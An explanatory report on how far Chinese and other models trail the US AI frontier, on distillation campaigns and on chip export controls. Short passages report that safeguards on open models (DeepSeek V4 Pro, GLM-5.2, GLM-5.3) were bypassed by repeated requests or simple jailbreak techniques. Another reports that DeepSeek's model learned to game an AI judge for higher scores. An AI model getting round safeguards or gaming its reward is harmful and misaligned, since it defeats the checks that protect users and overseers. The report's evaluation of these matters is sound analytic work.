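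## How far other countries' AI models trail the frontier

The lag between AI models is easier to measure than the lag between fighter jets, because researchers can give every model the same tests and look up its release date. But for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, estimates of the lag behind the frontier range from two to eight months, mostly because researchers chose different tests.

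### From test answers to months

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates models' capabilities with item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing. CAISI's formula is the same as Epoch AI's but without the slope, so a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

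CAISI publishes capability on a stretched scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, with margins of error of just under 30 points. The formula then implies these success rates:

| Difficulty of task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 97% | 99% |
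| 800 | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 1,200 | 9% | 24% | 59% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is 460 points behind GPT-5.5 in every row, but its success rate is eight percentage points lower on the easy task and about 50 points lower on the hard one.

Epoch AI uses each benchmark's overall score, while CAISI uses results on individual tasks and gives each subject equal weight. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation covered hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so the one abstract reasoning test counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined.

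CAISI estimates a model's lag in months by finding an American model at the same level of capability and comparing their release dates. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The formula assumes that a stronger model has the same advantage on every task, but in practice the advantage varies. CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. On one mathematics contest it scored 93%, slightly better than GPT-5, which was three months old. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, compared with 74% for GPT-5 and 47% for Claude Opus 4, which was by then more than five months old. A single figure for the lag averages over these differences, so it depends on how much weight each subject gets.

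### Averages since 2023

Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model available and counted back to the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The longest lag was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

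When those data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores about a point higher than o3 in Epoch AI's later results, so by a strict comparison China took nine months to surpass o3.

Averaging over days matters because a follower's lag grows until its next release. Suppose a follower releases a model every six months, and each one is two months behind the frontier on its first day. The lag reaches eight months just before the next release and averages five, but measuring only on release days would give two.

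*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to measure how far a model trails the best closed models on the day its developer publishes the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the newest leading Chinese model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although the model hadn't changed.

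Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the frontier by three months on average from January 2023 to October 2025 and by four months from January to May 2026, both shorter than its estimate for China. For the four-month figure, Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open model as level with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. An open model can therefore count as having caught up even if it is probably worse, so a stricter rule gives a longer lag of six months.

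The gap averaged eight points over the same period (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). OpenAI took eight and a half months, about twice the four-month estimate, to advance by about that much from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

### Public tests and held-out tests

In its technical report, DeepSeek put V4 Pro roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag came from a different set of tests, two of which used questions that aren't public. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is the non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, though a few outside companies may have seen its questions.

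| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Mostly private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro appears to rival Opus 4.6 on the public tests but is far behind it on the private ones. The most likely reason is that public questions, or very similar ones, get into the training data. But the public and private tests also cover different subjects. Chinese models do relatively badly on some public tests of hacking too, so whether a test is public or private can't explain all the results in the table.

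The result is open to question because CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and outsiders can't inspect PortBench. But CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw any scores. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up less likely.

People outside government found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the team that runs a private coding test called WeirdML, uses about 110 measurements from 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, the team set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model passing each threshold and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months, the same as Raschka's 130 days. The most recent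 lags were eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones.

The team lists several reasons why its private-benchmark figure could be too high. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, and closed models have had some exposure to the ARC questions, which may have inflated their scores. But hosting can't explain CAISI's eight-month figure, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings.

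The WeirdML team suspects that the gap is even larger on real work, because closed developers have more business customers and pay less attention to benchmarks, but it calls this speculation. The evidence does support treating lags measured on public tests as a lower bound.

The same analysis helps explain why Epoch found an average lag of seven months for Chinese models but only three for open ones. Chinese open models were notably further behind the frontier than open models in general until Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, after which the two groups' lags were nearly the same.

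### Hacking

Estimating the lag in one subject avoids the problem of how to weight several, and governments have tested hacking more closely than any other subject. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

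The shorter figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, ranging from problems for a data analyst to ones for someone with ten years of experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The longer figure comes from simulated computer networks. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the model has to complete a 32-step attack on a company with about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model for hacking even when it was new. So the range of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on this test.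 AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also matches the model to Opus 4.6 in hacking. Across all subjects, it matches GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai had claimed that its model ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below Opus 4.6 and no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's published scores for GLM-5.2 leave out ARC-AGI-2, a test on which DeepSeek had done badly, so the drop in the estimated lag from eight months to six may partly reflect a change of tests.

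A website that tracks the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives much shorter lags for both models. With its figures included, the estimates are:

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro, months behind | GLM-5.2, months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own account | about 2 | 2 at most |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | 5 | 4 |
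| AISI, simulated networks | more than 7 | just under 7 |
| CAISI, all subjects | about 8 | about 6 |

AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open models would soon repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, did not repeat that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

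Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which shows it can break into a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone gives it a way in. The simulation has no human defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences for the model.

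An open model that could build complete attacks arrived within about two months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build them unaided, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 in a similar position on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. This lag is no shorter than the one AISI measured in July, so the gap, which had been narrowing since 2025, may have stopped shrinking.

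### Safeguards on the followers' models

The lag in months measures differences in capability, but misuse also depends on which requests models refuse. Developers of closed models can monitor customers, block requests and ban accounts. Those protections don't apply to someone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model, and that person can also undo the training that makes the model refuse requests.

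CAISI found GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions, and in more detail, than the American models did. It resisted attempts to hijack it through planted emails and documents better than other open-weight models.

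UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some tasks in AISI's tests, but repeating the request a few times overcame the refusals. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their protections on.

The institutes switched off the American models' protections for the capability tests, to measure the most the models could do. The public can't use those versions, so a criminal may get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable American model, and the scores alone don't show this.

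The open models were cheaper too. At advertised prices, one long run on an AISI network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Why percentages mislead

CAISI's other results suggest that Kimi K3 was roughly three to five months behind the frontier in hacking at its release, even though it scored 32.2% against the frontier's 76.2%. It did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched to a model from early February 2026. It did worse on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5, which came out in late April and scored 41% in CAISI's earlier run. The estimate is rough because the earlier and joint runs aren't perfectly comparable, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21% in the first and 24% in the second. The gap in scores was wide because the frontier had just advanced very fast.

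Percentages can also make a gap look too small. Stanford's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a public leaderboard, which Caixin Global reported as near parity. People choose between two models' answers, and the leaderboard converts their votes into ratings. Top ratings are around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of that size means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

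The percentage means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave all the predicted votes unchanged but cut the American lead to 1.6%. Most people's questions are also too easy to separate two very good models. The leaderboard is decent evidence that Chinese chatbots are pleasant to use, which matters for competition between companies. It is much weaker evidence of whether a model can attack a network or do a week of engineering.

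Some quantities do convert sensibly into months. The nonprofit METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones do, and that the length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. The lag is then

5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4 months.

Mozilla has an interest in the result because it makes open-source software and campaigns for it, but its figure is close to Epoch's four months. It also finds a shorter doubling time for open models, 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but this projection rests on little data. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* pointed out in spring 2026 that METR had not tested a Chinese model since November 2025.

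A gap in index points also widens suddenly after a big release, as it did with GPT-5.5 Pro. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That was more than 11 points above Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June and which was the leading public model in the September results. At the old rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would have risen by about six points between June and November.

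### Has China caught up?

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has claimed that China has caught up. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that when Moonshot announced the model in July 2026, other analysts thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks".

Moonshot AI's Kimi models are still less capable than the best American model on every broad index cited here. Kimi K3 was about three months behind by Raschka's measure and more than four by Epoch's. Kimi K3.1 Pro is closer, but on 3 December 2026 it scored 337 on the index Raschka uses, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. It also trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's other index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

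The claim is easier to defend if it means that the best Chinese developers are now in the same group as the American ones. Meta, a large American company with plenty of chips, released Muse Spark in April 2026, two months after OpenAI and Anthropic had passed that level on Epoch AI's scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also about two months behind on the day its weights came out, though that comparison uses a different index and public tests that probably overstate its ability.

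China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best American one in early December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's count, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

It is harder to tell whether China is catching up. AISI's hacking results indicate that it was, at least up to July 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* estimates that the lag fell from almost 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. Epoch's average lag for open models rose slightly, from 3 months to 4. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since, on both private and public benchmarks.

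Whether the lag appears to be growing or shrinking depends heavily on the starting date. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, when the lag was widest according to the tracking website, and R1 less than four weeks later, when it was narrowest according to the WeirdML team. A trend line will therefore tend to fall if it starts from V3 and rise if it starts from R1.

The tests also change, since benchmarks that separated the models of 2023 are now too easy, and those of 2026 would have been too hard for the earlier models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that no fixed set of tests can measure the gap across several years, and it uses a new set for each era. By its count, open models passed GPT-3.5 Turbo only with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than a year behind it. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind the frontier of its time. When estimates for one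 well-known model differ this much, a change of a month or two in the average gap isn't good evidence of a trend.

All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models, such as Mythos Preview in the six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too, but they publish most of their best work, while American companies have held back some of theirs for safety or commercial reasons. Counting unreleased models would therefore probably increase the estimated lag, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

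In late 2026, the best Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind the best public American ones in general ability. The low end of that range is based on public tests and the high end on private ones. Most of the private results date from the spring and summer, and none have been published yet for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Moonshot's uneven results, which are another reason to wait for private tests of K3.1 Pro before accepting the 64-day figure.

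### Other countries

Few researchers measure lags for countries other than China. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* (2025) counted seven countries with models at or near the frontier. It put China less than six months behind the United States, and seventh-place Israel about 11 months behind. South Korea, France, Britain and Canada fell in between.

Epoch AI's scores give a rough estimate of how far France trails. The French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025, and it scored 134.9. An Anthropic model from October 2024 scored within a point of that, so Mistral was at least six and a half months behind at launch. The margin of error on Mistral's score runs from 125 to 136, so the lag could be much longer. The United Arab Emirates' lag is harder to estimate. Its Falcon-40B came out ten weeks after GPT-4 in 2023 and scored 24 points lower, but Epoch's record doesn't go back far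 enough to show when American models were at that level.

Britain's position depends on whether Google DeepMind counts as British. In the results up to December 2025, Epoch listed the company's models as both American and British, which would have put Britain at or near the frontier when Gemini 3 Pro came out. The May 2026 table lists them only as American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American and so is much of its computing power. For export controls, where the chips are and which government can give the company orders probably matter more than where the researchers work.

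Any country can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. In early December 2026, a government with enough chips to run it could therefore use a model about three months behind the public frontier, by Raschka's measure, even if it couldn't build one as capable itself.

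## How know-how passes between AI developers

American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, but Chinese developers still follow within months. A follower without the weights can learn from published research, see from a product launch that something is possible, hire people who have worked for the leader, or train a model on the leader's outputs (distillation). Gan's catch-up equation combines these routes into one diffusion term, although some are much easier to block than others.

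### Who reproduced GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, traces what happened next, using nine case studies and conversations with about 30 experts. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it for another year. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, came out 23 months after OpenAI's paper.

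Compute was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3, followed by finding people who knew how to train models of that size. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including experiments and failed runs, and that Meta spent $6 million two years later, partly because chips had improved. A larger compute budget could make up for less skill. Only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with $2 million for compute, but with $10 million, about four people with two years' experience between them would have been enough.

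Neither obstacle fully explains Meta's 23-month delay. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) reports that the project took 78 days and that the paper came out four months after training ended, so about 16 of the 23 months passed before Meta started. Meta's late start contributed more to the delay than its speed of copying did, as with the imitators in Mansfield's studies.

Cottier also estimated how much difference particular pieces of information made. The table includes EleutherAI, an independent research collective that tried to replicate GPT-3 on donated compute and fell short.

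| What the followers had or lacked | Estimated effect | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that GPT-3 worked | DeepMind and Google 6 months faster | 1 to 18 months |
| Had GPT-3's published training settings | EleutherAI 1 month faster | 0 to 3 months |
| Lacked ready-made training code | EleutherAI 2 months slower | 1 to 6 months |
| Lacked ready-made training code | Meta 2 weeks slower | 1 to 6 weeks |
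| Lacked a large enough public dataset | EleutherAI 4 weeks slower | 1 to 10 weeks |

These estimates are one researcher's judgments, and their ranges are wide. But they suggest that technical details mattered most to the weakest group, while the strongest groups gained mainly from learning that the approach worked. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips, but they hadn't realised how useful a much larger language model would be.

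Cottier couldn't tell whether DeepMind and Google learned this from the paper, from the excitement after people started using GPT-3, or from insiders. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 later gave the work "an organizational push". DeepMind therefore had someone with inside knowledge of OpenAI when this work began, but we don't know what he passed on.

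Staff movement is the hardest route to measure because it leaves little trace. Developers have more control over publication. OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper by about four months, and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper by about nine. Cottier thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly but doesn't say by how much. Meta, by contrast, released its engineers' logbook of problems during training with *OPT* (2022), sharing the kind of knowledge that usually stays in people's heads.

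### Reasoning models after o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning (training by reward), but it didn't publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online that November and released R1, including its weights, in January 2025. An open rival to o1-preview took four months to appear, compared with 23 months for an open equivalent of GPT-3.

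Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain how DeepSeek did it. They started with V3-Base, a model that DeepSeek had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model made 16 attempts, and a simple program checked the final answers. The training method then scored each attempt against the others:

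A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards),

where r is the attempt's own reward. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If four of the 16 are right, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

An experimental version, R1-Zero, had no other training in reasoning. Its score on a mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it began checking and revising its own work without being shown examples of how to do so. DeepSeek added several more stages to produce the finished R1, partly to make the reasoning readable.

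From the launch of OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek learned at least that reinforcement learning was worth a large effort. DeepSeek developed R1's scoring method itself and published it in early 2024, before o1 existed. It is harder to judge how much the training text owed to OpenAI. Guo and colleagues say they trained V3-Base, the model R1 was built on, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Those answers could matter because reinforcement learning only works on questions that the starting model sometimes gets right.

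American officials suspected DeepSeek of deliberately distilling OpenAI's models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that in 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer interface. When R1 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Outsiders can't verify this because they can't inspect DeepSeek's training data. But R1-Zero is good evidence that a competent developer can produce most of the improvement in mathematics on its own, once it has a strong base model and knows what to aim for.

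### What a student model learns

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" on the replies. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(next token | question and answer so far),

added up over all the teacher's answers. This makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. It is the same calculation that developers use to train on ordinary text, but the developer can choose questions on exactly the skills it wants, and the answers often show how to solve a problem step by step.

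Training one model on another's answers is common and often uncontroversial. DeepSeek used R1 to train several smaller models, which then reasoned better than their standard versions. A small number of examples can be enough to help. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University from November 2024, two months after o1-preview was released. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train an Alibaba model.

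A teacher model can also write exercises or grade the student model's work. Grading is especially useful for tasks such as writing, where no simple program can check the result. Guo and colleagues found that when they used a model as the judge for too long, their own model learned to get higher scores without giving better answers, so they limited that part of the training to a few hundred steps. A more capable judge would probably be harder to exploit in this way.

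The student model is trained only on the teacher model's answers to the questions people asked it. Those answers don't show how to do anything the teacher refuses to do, and if the company hides the teacher's reasoning, they contain only its conclusions. The student's developer doesn't learn how the leading developer created the ability, so it can't use the same method to go further. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

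Distillation reduces the compute a developer needs but doesn't eliminate it. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it lets a team with few chips get repeated use out of one expensive query. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation still needs advanced chips, so chip controls limit it too. The two claims are compatible, because a teacher model's answers can replace some of a follower's experiments, but the follower still has to train the student model.

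### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said it had detected new methods meant to get around its defences. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. On 23 February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account, with figures for three Chinese developers:

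| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically acceptable answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in long tasks, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said the three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that it had traced each campaign to a particular company with high confidence. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

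The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the companies gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges equal less than 3% of the 5.3 million attempts R1-Zero made during training, but a model can learn far more from a better model's answer than from another failed attempt. Even if all 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would equal about 0.2% of the text used to train V3-Base. At that volume, distillation can improve a model a developer has already built, but it can't replace the work of building one. Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports chip controls, says Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but its figures count requests and don't measure how much the models improved.

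The US government at first responded mostly with statements. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, published a memo accusing organisations based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American developers but, as The Next Web noted, announced no sanctions. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill that would publicly list the companies responsible and allow sanctions against them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* adds that American developers were sharing little information with each other about the campaigns because they worried about breaking antitrust law.

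In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, 2026, in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It said distillation was a neutral and common technique, that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and that China would retaliate if the United States acted against its developers (Xinhua, 2026, in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models.

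In October Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and introduced new safeguards, including one that makes its models' reasoning harder to extract. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any company on its export blacklist over distillation.

The two sides still disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side has published a measurement. Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any particular laboratory relies on distillation.

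### Do distilled models fail at hacking?

Comparing the strengths and weaknesses of followers' models is one way to look for the effects of distillation. The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's results are consistent with distillation. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of general knowledge and programming but very little on building attacks. A model trained on those answers could do well on ordinary benchmarks and badly on tests of building attacks, as Kimi K3 seemed to.

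The reasoning seems sound, but it implies that Chinese models would be further behind in hacking than in other subjects, and the measured lags don't clearly show that. Kimi K3 was about as far behind in hacking as it was overall, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag in hacking isn't clearly different from CAISI's estimate of its lag across all subjects. These estimates come from different tests, so a small extra lag in hacking could go unnoticed, but a large one should be visible.

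DeepSeek V4 Pro was also far behind on private tests of software engineering and abstract reasoning, areas that American companies have no reason to block. This looks more like a general weakness on hard or unfamiliar tasks. Distillation could cause that, since the student model is trained on many examples of common problems and few of rare ones. Tuning a model for public benchmarks could also cause it, as could having too little compute for reinforcement learning.

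The timing also weakens the accusation about Kimi K3. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it had less than seven weeks to collect Fable's answers and train on them. Training on them in that time could have improved a nearly finished model, but it probably doesn't account for most of what Kimi K3 can do.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later managed complete attacks. Either Z.ai got useful examples past the American companies' filters, or it didn't need them. The second explanation is plausible, because a program can check whether an attack works, just as DeepSeek's program checked answers to math problems.

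### If the leaders publish less and restrict access

Even if American companies published nothing, followers could still use open research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that this research is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Chinese developers contribute a good deal of it. For example, DeepSeek published how it trained R1, so other Chinese companies could use the same method no matter what OpenAI kept secret.

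Followers can also find many improvements themselves. Scher cites a finding that developers came up with about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments don't work in a very large model, and finding out which ones do is more expensive. Secrecy therefore helps the leader most by hiding the results of its large experiments, including the failures. But staff who change jobs take those results with them, and Scher considers such secrets hard to protect because they are so small.

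Selling a model reveals what it can do, which shows rivals what is possible. A company can delay this by postponing the launch, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but can't prevent it once the model is on sale.

Access to outputs is easier to restrict, though every paying customer has to see some. The first sign that the restrictions work came in November 2026. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but was behind schedule. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation, though this is one anonymous account of one model. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, which suggests a delay of a month or two.

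It will be hard to learn much more from GLM-5.5, because a new American rule on overseas computing took effect on 19 November and may delay the model further. Developers that distill other companies' models can also switch to different ones. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access (Constantin, 2026). Restrictions by two companies may therefore achieve little unless the others adopt them too.

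If all the leading developers restricted access to their models, the effect would probably be uneven. Progress would slow most in coding, tool use, long tasks and grading answers, where the campaigns that Anthropic described were concentrated. Followers would still train their own base models, design their own chip clusters and run reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check. Attacks are among the easier things for a program to check, so restricting access might hold back Chinese office assistants more than the Chinese hacking tools that a government worried about misuse would want to slow.

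## What chip controls have done to China's progress

Chinese developers can read American papers and train on the outputs of American models, but they still need chips, and since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best chips from them. Four years later, China's best models are still some months behind. That lag alone doesn't show whether the controls have failed. They may have, or they may have offset a large improvement in Chinese developers' ability to build models.

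### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It had restricted some chipmaking equipment since 2019. On 7 October 2022 it issued a much broader rule on advanced chips, supercomputers and the equipment for making chips, which it tightened a year later in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Companies adapted to each rule, and the government then changed it:

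| Date | American action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips with both high computing speed and fast links to other chips, and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Licences for fast chips even if their links are slow | Nvidia designed the H20, with about 15% of the H100's computing speed but more memory |
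| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Chinese companies had already stocked up |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July and August 2025 | H20 sales allowed again, with 15% of revenue going to the US government | Beijing discouraged companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | H200 sales allowed in principle | Almost no deliveries for eight months |
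| November 2026 | Licences for supplying large amounts of rented computing | Cloud companies delayed or cancelled business |

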